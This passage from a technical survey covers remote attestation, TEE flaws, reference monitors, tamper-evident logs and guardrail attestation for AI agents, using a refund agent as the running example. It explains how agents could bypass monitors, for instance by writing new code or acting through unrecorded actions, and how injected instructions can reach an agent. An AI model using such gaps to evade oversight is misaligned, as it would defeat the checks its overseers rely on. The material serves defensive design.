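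The paper recommends evaluating two existing Linux features, dm-verity and fs-verity. Both divide the data into small blocks and check each block against a tree of hashes whenever Linux reads it from the disk, so a change at the second reading causes an error. Linux has since added an option, in version 5.19 (2022), for IMA to use fs-verity's hashes. This solves the problem for the files it covers, but the operator has to select it. IMA's ordinary hash of a whole file still can't show whether the disk returns the same data later.

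### Recording when the code last changed

Malware can evade frequent attestation by removing itself before each report. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that an operator attests once a day. Malware could falsify the readings and restore the original program just before the check. Random timing doesn't help if the malware can detect the request and erase itself before the measurement begins.

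The RATA system adds a small piece of hardware that records when the device's program memory last changed. Software can't alter the record, and every attestation report includes it. Suppose a meter produces a clean report at midnight on Monday. Malware replaces the program at 6 a.m. on Tuesday and restores it at 11 p.m. The midnight report on Tuesday shows the same program hash but gives 11 p.m. as the time of the last change. If the operator didn't send an update then, it knows something is wrong.

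One version of RATA needs a secure clock synchronized with the verifier's. Many cheap devices don't have one, so a second version works without a clock but requires the device to authenticate each request for a report.

RATA can also make attestation faster. If nothing has changed since the last good report, the device usually doesn't have to process its whole memory again.

The researchers proved that both versions meet a formal definition of security against this attack if the implementation follows a set of precise rules, and they used automated tools to verify that it does. The implementation runs on the MSP430, a simple microcontroller from Texas Instruments. The researchers expect the method to suit similar chips, which have a single core, run at about 1 to 16 MHz and can address about 64 KB of memory. These chips run programs directly from program memory and don't use virtual memory.

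The proof doesn't cover the shop's server, because the server has many cores, uses virtual memory and loads new programs all the time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also leave some attacks, including those that corrupt data or misuse existing code, to other methods.

### Measuring a TEE again while it runs

A larger device can hash its software again at intervals. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) applied this to TrustZone, a technology that divides an ARM processor into a normal side and a protected side. Most earlier monitors for these devices ran on the protected side and checked the normal one, so they couldn't detect an attack on the protected side.

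PDRIMA runs inside the protected side's kernel. It hashes the kernel and the protected applications when they load, and records certain events, such as calls to sensitive functions. If enough time has passed since the last measurement, it hashes the code again and compares the result with the original. If the two differ, it blocks the call or raises an alarm, depending on its settings. It adds each result to a log in which every entry contains the hash of the previous one. A verifier can request a signed copy with a fresh nonce.

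On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small low-cost computer, PDRIMA increased the protected kernel's start-up time by about 32%, from 285 to 376 milliseconds. Protected applications took 22% to 28% longer to load with measurement alone, and 35% to 40% longer when PDRIMA also compared the measurements with approved values.

These repeated measurements could catch a lasting change to the engine's code that the original measurement would miss. But they cover only the parts of a program that should stay constant, so they would miss a change to a refund limit stored in ordinary data. An attacker could also change the code and restore it before the next measurement. Mao and Chang exclude such check-to-use attacks from their threat model, citing the RATA paper. PDRIMA is also part of the kernel it checks, so an attacker who takes over the kernel might be able to turn it off.

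### Attesting the rules for later changes

Microsoft's Parma instead attests the rules that will govern later changes, so a verifier can rely on the start-up report for as long as the server runs. Johnson, Volos and colleagues designed it for containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need (*Parma*, 2023). Microsoft uses it for confidential containers in its Azure cloud service.

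Suppose the shop runs its gateway in one container and its engine and refund policy in another, both inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The cloud company's host software, which runs outside the protected area, tells the guest agent, a program inside it, which containers to start. An ordinary launch digest covers the operating system and the guest agent, but not the containers that the host sends later. The host could wait until the payment company had checked the report and released the shop's payment key, then load a container that steals the key. A newer report wouldn't help, because the attack happens after the payment company has acted on the report.

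Parma adds an execution policy, a list of what the guest agent may do. This is separate from the refund policy, which is just one of the files in the shop's container. The process has five steps:

1. The shop writes the execution policy and hashes it.
2. When the host starts the virtual machine, it gives this hash to the hardware. The hardware puts the hash in every attestation report from that machine, in a field that can't change afterward.
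3. The host sends the policy itself to the virtual machine, which hashes it and checks that the result matches the field.
4. The payment company checks the report and releases the payment key only if the launch digest and the policy hash are both the expected ones.
5. The guest agent consults the policy before each action on a fixed list, and refuses any action that the policy doesn't allow.

If the host substitutes a laxer policy and supplies the hash of that policy, the check in step 3 succeeds. But the report then contains a different hash from the one the payment company expects, so the company does not release the key.

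The list has 17 kinds of action. These are some of them:

| Action | What the policy examines |
|---|---|
| Attach a disk | Hash of its contents, and where it will appear |
| Combine disks into one file system | Which disks, and in what order |
| Create a container | Command, settings, working folder and attached folders |
| Run a program | Command, settings and working folder |
| Shut down a container | Which container |
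| Dump debugging information | Nothing more, since the request has no details to examine |

What the policy allows can also depend on earlier actions. For example, once the guest agent has attached a disk at a location, the policy can block a second disk there.

Parma uses dm-verity for the containers' read-only files, so the virtual machine checks their contents each time it reads them. If the disk returned different data on a later read, as in the attack on IMA, the check would cause an error. If someone raised the refund limit in the shop's container, the container's hash would change and the execution policy would reject it.

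A simpler design would put all the software that controls the containers inside the TEE. This would protect the shop from the cloud company, but the shop could still run any command. Parma's execution policy limits the shop too, so a customer who has checked the report and read the policy doesn't have to trust the shop to start only the declared containers.

The policy adds very little to the TEE's performance overhead. In a standard set of processor tests, performance fell by 13.1% with the TEE alone and 13.4% with Parma added. On a server running AI models, the TEE reduced performance by 26% and Parma by about 1% more. Parma adds little because the guest agent consults the execution policy only when the host tries to start or change something, so a customer's refund request doesn't trigger a check.

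### Why every later state should be safe

Johnson and colleagues describe their argument as a proof by induction. Let S₀ be the virtual machine just after launch, and call a state safe if nobody has tampered with the containers or exposed their data. The argument needs three premises:

1. S₀ is safe.
2. If a state is safe and the policy permits an action, the state after that action is also safe.
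3. The state changes only through actions that the policy has permitted.

The machine can get from S₀ to its next state, S₁, only through a permitted action (third premise), so S₁ is safe (second premise). The same reasoning applies to S₂, S₃ and every later state. Nobody has to measure the machine again, because the report identifies both the starting state and the rules for changing it.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the premises, and the paper doesn't prove all of them formally. The first premise depends on the hardware and on the software in the launch digest, which includes a whole Linux operating system. The SEV-SNP attack in *Mior*, described earlier, would break this premise, because the virtual machine starts without important memory protections. For the second premise, the paper says the researchers carefully designed the rules to keep the system safe. This gives some confidence,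 but much less than a machine-checked proof like the one for Cedar's validator.

The third premise covers only the host's requests to the guest agent. A malformed refund request that exploits a bug in the gateway could change the gateway's memory without any of the 17 actions taking place.

The shop could also accidentally break the link to its refund policy. If the engine downloads new rules from a web server every 20 seconds, as Open Policy Agent can, replacing a $500 limit with a $5,000 one requires no action from the guest agent, and the execution policy's hash stays the same. If the shop instead put the refund policy inside the container, each new limit would require a new container, execution policy and hash, and the payment company would have to update its rules for releasing the key. Johnson and colleagues list this as a drawback for urgent security fixes. For a refund limit that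 changes twice a year, the extra work is probably worthwhile because outsiders would see every change.

Parma has another gap in the disk space where containers write data. The virtual machine encrypts this space and detects forged data, but the host can return an older version of a block. If the shop kept its daily refund total there, the host could restore an earlier total from that day and let the agent spend the same budget again. The shop should keep such totals in protected memory, or in an outside database that the host doesn't control.

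### Three flaws in Kata Containers

Kata Containers, a separate open-source system with a similar design, runs containers inside small virtual machines. Open Source For You describes version 4.0 as a foundation for isolating AI agents. In Kata's confidential version, an agent program inside the virtual machine is supposed to check every request from the host against a policy written in Rego.

Researchers disclosed three flaws in this system in 2026, none of which involved altering the policy. If an operator had attested the policy's hash, as Parma does, the hash could still have matched during all three attacks.

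The first flaw broke the third premise. NVD's *CVE-2026-64676 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that a new memory-management feature added two operations that skipped the policy check. Even if the policy refused every request, the host could use them to make the virtual machine move data out of memory or rearrange it, which would slow the containers down. The host couldn't read the data or run its own code, and the feature was off by default. Version 4.0.0 added the missing checks.

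The damage was limited because of what these two operations happened to do. The same omission in an operation that runs programs would have given the host control of the containers. Developers can look for such omissions by loading a policy that refuses everything and trying each operation, since any that still works has no check.

The second flaw was more serious. The host may copy files into a shared folder inside the virtual machine. A rule checked that each file's path was in that folder, but it didn't check where links pointed. So the host could write anywhere in the containers' files, overwrite programs and extract data, even in a confidential virtual machine (NVD, 2026). The flaw affected versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0.

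The agent consulted the policy for these requests, so the third premise held for them. The second premise failed in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose "safe" means that the host has changed nothing outside the shared folder. Creating a link inside the folder is then safe, and so is writing an ordinary file there. Once the folder contains a link that leads outside, however, writing to a permitted path can change a file somewhere else. Each action is safe when taken from the starting state, but the second premise has to hold in every state the system can reach.

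The usual remedy in a proof by induction is to strengthen the definition of "safe", in this case by adding that no link in the folder leads outside. The old rule then fails immediately, because it permits the host to create such a link.

The actual fix works in much the same way. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-41326*, reproduces the patch, which adds three restrictions:

- The host can't place a link directly in the top level of the shared folder.
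- A link can't contain "..", which means "go up one folder".
- A link must give a location relative to its own, not a full path from the top of the file system.

The agent also now passes the link's destination to the policy as text. Previously, the destination was in the request's raw data, where a Rego rule couldn't easily examine it.

A solver might not have caught this mistake. It could have proved, correctly, that the old rule accepted only paths inside the shared folder. It could have found the flaw only if someone had included links in the mathematical description of the file system.

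The third flaw was in the tool that generates Kata's policies. *CVE-2026-77176* (Huber, 2026) reports that the generated rules didn't sufficiently check which storage a new container uses and where its contents appear. A malicious host operator could place content of their choice over sensitive locations. This also broke the second premise, because the policy permitted an action that made the system unsafe. At the shop, the host might start the approved engine with the approved command but make it read a refund policy with a $5,000 limit.

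Red Hat's *Kata-containers* (2026) rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. A researcher reported it on August 17, 2026, and it became public three days later. Huber announced that version 4.1.0 would include the fix.

Installing the new tool doesn't repair a policy the old one already generated. The shop would have to generate the policy again, publish the new hash and ask the payment company to stop accepting the old hash. Until it does, a server with the faulty policy could still produce a valid report and obtain the payment key.

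Verifiers therefore need to hear about flaws promptly. Kata's maintainers planned to disclose the link flaw on April 22, 2026, and it appeared in the US database two days later. But they didn't send the required notice to a public security mailing list, and the flaw wasn't reported there until Solar Designer posted it on May 13. A payment company that relied on that list could have kept releasing keys to vulnerable servers for three weeks.

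## Can a runtime monitor show that every action was checked?

An attestation report can show that the shop's server started the right gateway, engine and policy, but not that every refund went through them. If the agent has its own payment key, it can pay a customer without contacting the gateway, much as the host could use the two Kata operations that skipped the policy check. The shop needs a monitor that every refund must go through, and a way to show afterwards that every refund was checked.

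### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a legitimate user who writes a program to take control of the machine. Friendly attackers, known as tiger teams, had succeeded in every known attempt to break into such systems. The panel noted that even a failed attempt would prove little, because other flaws might remain.

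It recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The hardware and software that carry out these checks must meet three requirements:

- **Nobody can tamper with them.**
- **They always run.** If some programs can skip the checks, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
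- **They are small enough to analyze and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that the checks always run and give the right answer.

Complete mediation is the requirement that the checks always run. Anderson's example of a system without it is a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each program to its own memory. The hardware suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf, such as by reading a file. Even if the operating system did the checking at those times, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyze completely.

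The shop has the same problem if its agent holds the payment key and is supposed to ask the gateway before each refund. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls this voluntary compliance, because the agent can skip this step. The agent would then be part of the security mechanism, and nobody can test a language model completely. The gateway enforces compliance only if it sits between the agent and the payment company. A gateway can be fairly small, but the operating system it runs on usually isn't.

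### Refund rules that a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch one execution of a program step by step and can halt it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing that follows can repair it. More exactly, let x be a sequence of actions and let x[1..i] be its first i actions. The rule is a safety property if:

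x breaks the rule ⇒ for some i, every sequence that starts with x[1..i] breaks the rule

The monitor must either halt the execution or let it continue based only on x[1..i], the part observed so far. If some continuation would still obey the rule, halting may stop an acceptable execution. If the violation never becomes certain, the monitor can't halt at any point without that risk.

Here is how this applies to some possible refund rules:

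| Rule | Can the gateway enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund over $500 without approval | Yes | It can stop the refund that would break the rule |
| No more than $10,000 in refunds a day | Yes | It can keep a running total, if it has a reliable clock |
| Every returned item eventually leads to a refund | No | However long the customer has waited, the shop could still pay |
| Every returned item leads to a refund within five days | No | Halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
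| A customer's postcode never affects the refund | No | One refund doesn't show what a customer elsewhere would have received |

The five-day deadline is a safety property, since nothing can repair a missed deadline, but the gateway can't enforce it and can only report the failure. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, because halting the program also stops the count.

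The shop can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that it can enforce. To keep postcodes from affecting refunds, the gateway could refuse all the agent's requests to read a postcode. This would also block harmless uses, such as checking a delivery address, and the agent might still guess the customer's location from a phone number.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to AI agents whose actions can't be undone. A gate in front of such actions can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, but not the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the customer was about to confirm. A monitor that could hold the payment and release it later would avoid this problem. The shop could also change the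 rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which an ordinary gate can enforce.

The claim that E(P, a, s) = allow for every action that took effect is a safety property, because one forbidden refund makes it permanently false. A gateway can therefore enforce it if every action passes through the gateway and the facts it uses are accurate.

### Rules about sequences of actions

An agent may have a legitimate reason to read a customer database or to email an outside address, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may be leaking customer data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that many of the violations organizations care about arise from such sequences, so a monitor has to evaluate each action in light of the earlier ones. Ordinary access control doesn't take earlier actions into account, and instructions in a prompt make a bad sequence less likely but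 can't stop one.

The paper treats a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes, and shared information about other agents. The shared information matters when, for example, a bank must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent could pass that knowledge to a trading agent even if each stayed within its own permissions.

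For most rules, the monitor can replace the full history with a short summary, such as the number of steps, whether a person has given approval, and the most sensitive data the agent has read.

One of the paper's example rules blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless one of its earlier steps was an approval. As written, the rule lets one approval cover every later external action, so a manager's approval of a $620 refund would also allow a $4,000 refund later in the same task. The shop should instead tie each approval to the hash of one request, as in the earlier refund example.

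Each policy returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. The monitor combines these numbers as follows:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 20 rules each return 0.05, v is about 0.64, so the monitor might block a step even though each rule's score is low. The paper lists this as an open problem. It doesn't arise for most refund rules, which return only 0 or 1.

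The paper's method checks the agent's definition against a stored hash only when a task starts. A task can have thousands of steps, and an agent that can run code might write a new function halfway through that sends emails without using the monitored email tool. The initial hash check can't reveal that function. It also doesn't cover text the agent reads during the task, such as a support ticket with hidden instructions from an attacker. Hashing the definition again before each step would catch a changed prompt or tool list, but not code that runs outside the definition. For high-risk uses, the paper recommends restricting the agent's ability to run code or confining the code to a monitored environment.

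### Watching what a command does

A rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending one. Schneider warned that some ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". This is a serious problem for agents that write and run their own programs, because a short script can open files and contact other computers in ways that are hard to predict from its text.

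*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) observes what each command does before letting it take effect. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the computer's files, records its system calls and holds its network requests. It translates these observations into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against rules written in Lean. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether saves the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

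In the paper's example, an agent may read a confidential inventory but not send it out. The agent first uploads a harmless report, which Tether allows. It then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent overwrote it. The mark also follows the data through any number of temporary files.

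Tether can't always detect whether information moved from one file to another. If a script reads one file and then writes to a second, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first. Here too, the enforced rule is stricter than the intended one, which causes some false alarms.

On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked all the attacks within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. It also excludes interactions with background programs and databases that Tether can detect and block entirely but can't trace in detail.

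The rules are small enough to prove theorems about, but Tether's trusted computing base also includes the operating system kernel, the software that traces system calls, the network proxy, and the component that infers actions. It would be hard to argue that all of this meets Anderson's size requirement.

### Three refund records

A regulator who wasn't watching the gateway has to rely on its decision records. The gateway can link them in a hash chain, in which each link depends on the previous one:

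hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

Suppose the shop pays three refunds on Monday:

1. $40, no approval needed
2. $620, approved by a manager
3. $75, no approval needed

The toy calculation from measured boot (multiply by 3, add the new value, keep the last two digits) shows what the chain can detect. Suppose the three records have the values 12, 5 and 8.

| What happens | Links in the chain |
|---|---|
| The log is complete and unchanged | 12, 41, 31 |
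| Someone alters record 2 (new value 6) | 12, 42, 34 |
| Someone removes record 2 | 12, 44 |
| Someone removes record 3 | 12, 41 |
| The shop pays a fourth refund that nobody records | 12, 41, 31 |

If someone alters record 2 but leaves the old links in place, the regulator recalculates the second link, gets 42 instead of 41, and knows something is wrong. A dishonest shop could recalculate that link and all the later ones, then sign them again. To detect this, the regulator needs its own copy of Monday evening's last link, 31. With a real hash function, an altered version of Monday's log would match that copy only if the shop found a hash collision.

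The regulator's copy also shows that record 3 is gone. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that without that copy, the shortened chain looks valid. For long logs, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree of hashes that auditors can use to check that a particular entry is still present and that today's log is consistent with the one they saw earlier.

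None of these methods detects the fourth refund. The chain protects only the records added to it, and this refund was never added. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states the general result that if the audited party chooses which entries to submit, no signature, hash chain or independent copy of those entries can establish that the party never broke a rule, because leaving out a violation could produce the same log.

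The records can still prove that the shop broke a rule. A genuine record of a $620 refund and a complete list of approvals with none for that refund are enough.

Records can also go missing by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* notes that several published designs write their logs in the background or continue when logging fails. Such a system is most likely to lose records when its database or network is failing, which is also when an investigator may need them most. The shop can avoid this by having the gateway save each record before it sends the payment, and refuse the refund if it can't save the record. If the gateway crashes between the two steps, it leaves a record without a payment, which is easier to find and less harmful than an unrecorded payment.

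The gateway should record refusals too. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft intended as information, not as a standard, proposes recording each decision whether or not an action follows. The log can then show that an agent attempted 50 forbidden refunds, or that the shop approved a refund it never paid, though the gateway can't force the shop to pay it.

### Finding the refund that nobody recorded

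One remedy, mentioned earlier, is to make the gateway the only thing that can pay refunds. Rhodes and Kang prove that the log contains every action within the system's declared boundary if four conditions hold:

- Every lasting change requires the credentials of one component, which they call the Effector.
- No other credentials can make such a change.
- The Effector waits for a signed receipt from the recorder before it acts.
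- The recorder's signing key is safe.

The proof is short and rests on three conditions: every change has to go through the Effector, the Effector never acts without a receipt, and nobody else can produce a receipt. Making these conditions true is harder. At the shop, a second payment key in an old backup would break them, and so would an employee who can issue refunds from the payment company's website. The shop should therefore ask the payment company for a list of every key and staff account that can move money, and cancel all but the gateway's.

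If the regulator doubts that the shop has done this, it can compare the decision records with the bank's own list of payments. If the bank lists refunds of $40, $620, $75 and $900 for Monday, and the log contains only the first three, the $900 refund either bypassed the gateway or went unrecorded.

Matching decision records to payments by amount could hide a problem when two customers receive the same sum, so it is safer for the gateway to put a unique identifier in both the record and the payment's reference field. The regulator should look for records without payments as well as payments without records, since a record without a payment may mean that the payment failed or that the shop used an account the regulator doesn't know about. It should also get the list of payments directly from the bank, because the shop could edit its own copy.

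There is some evidence that an independent record makes missing and false log entries much easier to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The comparison finds a forbidden refund only after the money has gone, and it works only for actions that somebody else records. A bank records payments, but there may be no outside record if the agent reads a customer's private messages or deletes a file. For those actions, the shop has to rely on controlling the credentials.

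### Runtime proof of execution

Rhodes and Kang combine the monitor, the records and the control of credentials in one design, which they call runtime proof of execution. Each execution has three parts:

- **The contract** states who is acting, what they may do, which version of the policy applies and when the permission expires.
- **The event stream** contains the signed, hash-linked records of what happened, including which event led to which.
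- **The replay context** contains what an auditor needs to run the execution again, such as the versions of the model and tools, the random seeds, and the responses that came from outside.

A program called the validator accepts the execution only if it is well formed and passes five checks. The execution must begin with a valid permission under a contract that nobody has revoked. The gateway must have allowed each action that had an effect, and the action must fall within what the gateway allowed. Refused requests must have changed nothing. The records must form an unbroken signed chain, and the inputs they refer to must match the replay context.

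Suppose an agent looks up a share price, and someone later changes the price in the saved response. The response no longer matches its hash in the event stream, so the validator rejects the execution.

Their soundness theorem, described earlier, also limits the chance that an attacker gets a bad execution past the validator. In simplified form:

chance of success ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

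The last three terms are the chances of an unrecorded action, an undeclared input and a faulty recording clock. If ε₁ is one in a thousand, the theorem's bound can't be lower than one in a thousand, however strong the hash function is. Besides safe keys, the theorem assumes a single logical gateway, so a system with several gateways that vote on decisions would need a new proof.

Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one computer. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, of which the gateway's decision took 1.1 and the recorder 0.8:

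| Workload | Without the system | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step task | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The 65.9% is high only because the action itself was so fast. If an agent takes three seconds to decide on a refund, an extra 2.7 milliseconds adds less than 0.1% to the time. A longer policy would take more time to check. The event records for a standard execution took about 1.1 KB after compression, but the saved inputs can take ten to a hundred times as much space for an agent that reads long documents.

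The validator also rejected every attack in the tests, which included 10,000 trials with altered records and 10,000 with actions that had skipped the gateway. This is limited evidence that every action was checked, because the actions that skipped the gateway still appeared in the event stream, where the validator could detect that they had no valid decision. It cannot reject an action that is missing from the stream.

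### A monitor inside protected hardware

Rhodes and Kang's design requires outsiders to trust whoever runs the gateway and recorder. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts the monitor inside a TEE so that a regulator doesn't have to trust the operator's server. KNOX is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings that the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide for testing AI systems before release.

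KNOX uses two language models. The planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls needed to carry it out. The executor then makes those calls and reads the results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The planner never sees these results, so they can't change its list.

For each request, the planner produces a policy manifest that lists the expected tool calls in order, the system calls those tools need, any stopping conditions, and the privacy law that applies. The TEE signs the manifest together with the request, so a regulator can check that the manifest came from the request.

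The monitor allows a tool call only if its hash equals that of the next call on the list, so the tool, its settings and its position must all match. This would be awkward for the shop, because if the agent has to look up an order to find the refund amount, the planner can't put the amount in the manifest beforehand. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions. They argue that a regulator can tell from the share of blocked actions whether an agent is ready for release.

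The monitor records every allowed and blocked call in a graph, which can branch when several agents share the work. A hash chain covers the contents and order of the records, and another hash covers the graph's shape. One hardware signature covers both hashes. To check a run, the regulator verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes, confirms which models were in use, and compares each call with the manifest.

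In tests with three executor models and 40 simulated services such as Gmail and Slack, the monitor made no mistakes about planned tool calls or stop conditions. This is expected, since these checks are simple comparisons. The tools returned placeholder responses, so the tests don't show how often KNOX would block useful work with real services.

A compromised tool can make system calls from inside its own code, where the monitor doesn't detect them. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of forbidden actions. Adding filters in the Linux kernel, set separately for each request, raised this to 100%.

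The hardware signature doesn't show that the server installed these filters. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding a measurement of the filters to the attestation report, but haven't yet done so. Until they do, the evidence doesn't support their claim that a regulator can confirm afterwards that no network access occurred.

KNOX added 18 to 53 milliseconds to runs that took between about 3 seconds and 4 minutes, an overhead of under 0.7% in every case. Building the graph took most of this time, and the hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the slowdown from running the models in a TEE. Duddu and colleagues cite benchmarks that put this slowdown below 7%, but the Parma tests described earlier found a 26% performance loss on a server running AI models.

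Privacy law needs more judgment than a comparison of hashes. A hospital's agent may be allowed to send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment, but not to a marketing company. KNOX therefore asks another language model whether each disclosure complies with the law. The results depended on which model acted as executor:

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
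|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, almost one in five unlawful disclosures got through. The graph for such a run would still have a valid signature and an unbroken chain, and it would record that the judge had approved the disclosure. The signature proves that this model made the judgment but doesn't prove that the judgment was right. The regulator can identify the model from the hash of the judge's weights and test it on the regulator's own cases.

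## What can an outsider verify about a deployed AI system's safeguards?

A customer who writes to a shop's AI agent sees only the reply and can't tell which model wrote it or whether a guardrail checked it. The shop could attach a hardware report or a cryptographic proof to the reply. If it doesn't, outsiders can only send requests and study the answers.

### A signed report that a guardrail ran

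Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a system for developers who want to keep their agent private but show that a public guardrail checks it. Both run inside a TEE:

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The agent's inputs and outputs pass through this program.
2. The TEE hashes the wrapper when it loads. This measurement, m, doesn't cover the agent, which the developer loads afterward.
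3. A user sends a message x, and the agent and guardrail produce a response r.
4. The wrapper computes d = H(x, r), and the TEE platform signs a report containing m and d.
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the public code, and recalculates d from the message and the response.

The paper also allows a shorter form in which d covers only the response. That would be risky for a response such as "Yes, that's safe", because the developer could obtain a report for it by asking a harmless question, then attach the report to the same answer to a dangerous question.

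Jin and colleagues tested the system with an OpenClaw agent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's checks detected every change. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but the trials didn't include attacks on the TEE or on flaws in the wrapper.

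Running inside the TEE added 25% to 38% to the time for each step:

| Step | Ordinary server | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the enclave has to hold a complete Linux system in memory, but this is still only about $140 a month.

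The guardrail's mistakes are a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and only 59% of what it flagged was really unsafe. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, is

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A reply that the guardrail wrongly passes gets the same valid report as a safe one. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can make such mistakes more likely by privately trying different wordings until one passes. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

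The unmeasured agent could also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. The paper suggests preventing this by letting the developer keep only text prompts private.

In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet. The report can show that the wrapper sent the text to that service, but not which model the service used. Running the guardrail in a TEE too would close this gap. The slowdown may be modest, since Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a TEE reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

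The shop's refund rule is easier to attest because the policy engine is ordinary software and needs no outside model. The wrapper could contain the gateway, the engine and the policy, with x as the refund request and r as the decision. The customer would still have to rely on the shop to say whether a manager had approved the refund.

Sometimes the rules have to stay secret. If a research funder uses an AI model to score proposals, applicants who know the rubric can write for the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record that links the hash of the submitted file, the hash of the text the model read, the measurement of the model and rubric, and the scores. Applicants can hash their own files to check that the funder used the right ones. An auditor can check that the measurement matches the approved model and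 rubric. But software outside the TEE converts each file to text, so the auditor also has to repeat the conversion to check that it didn't drop anything.

### Proving a result without revealing the rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, and it doesn't depend on trusted hardware. Suppose the shop keeps its policy P secret and publishes only the commitment h = H(P || z), where z is the random data that a commitment to a secret text needs. For a refund request a and facts s, the shop could prove this statement:

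*I know P and z such that H(P || z) = h and E(P, a, s) = allow.*

The customer learns that the committed policy allows the refund, but not what else the policy says. The proof takes the facts of the case as given, so it is still valid if one of them, such as an approval, is false.

Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

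A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The checker picks two random numbers, r = (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by them:

A × (B × r) = A × (28, 38) = (104, 236)

C × r = (104, 236)

If the server had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last result would be (104, 239), and the checker would notice. The check misses that error only if the second random number is zero, a one in two billion chance if the checker picks from two billion numbers. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 125 billion small multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

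In a real proof, the checker doesn't see the model's weights. The server commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and a hash of these commitments supplies the random numbers, so the server can't choose convenient ones. The server then reveals a few random combinations of the committed numbers. A zero-knowledge system also masks these combinations so they don't reveal the weights.

### How long the proofs take

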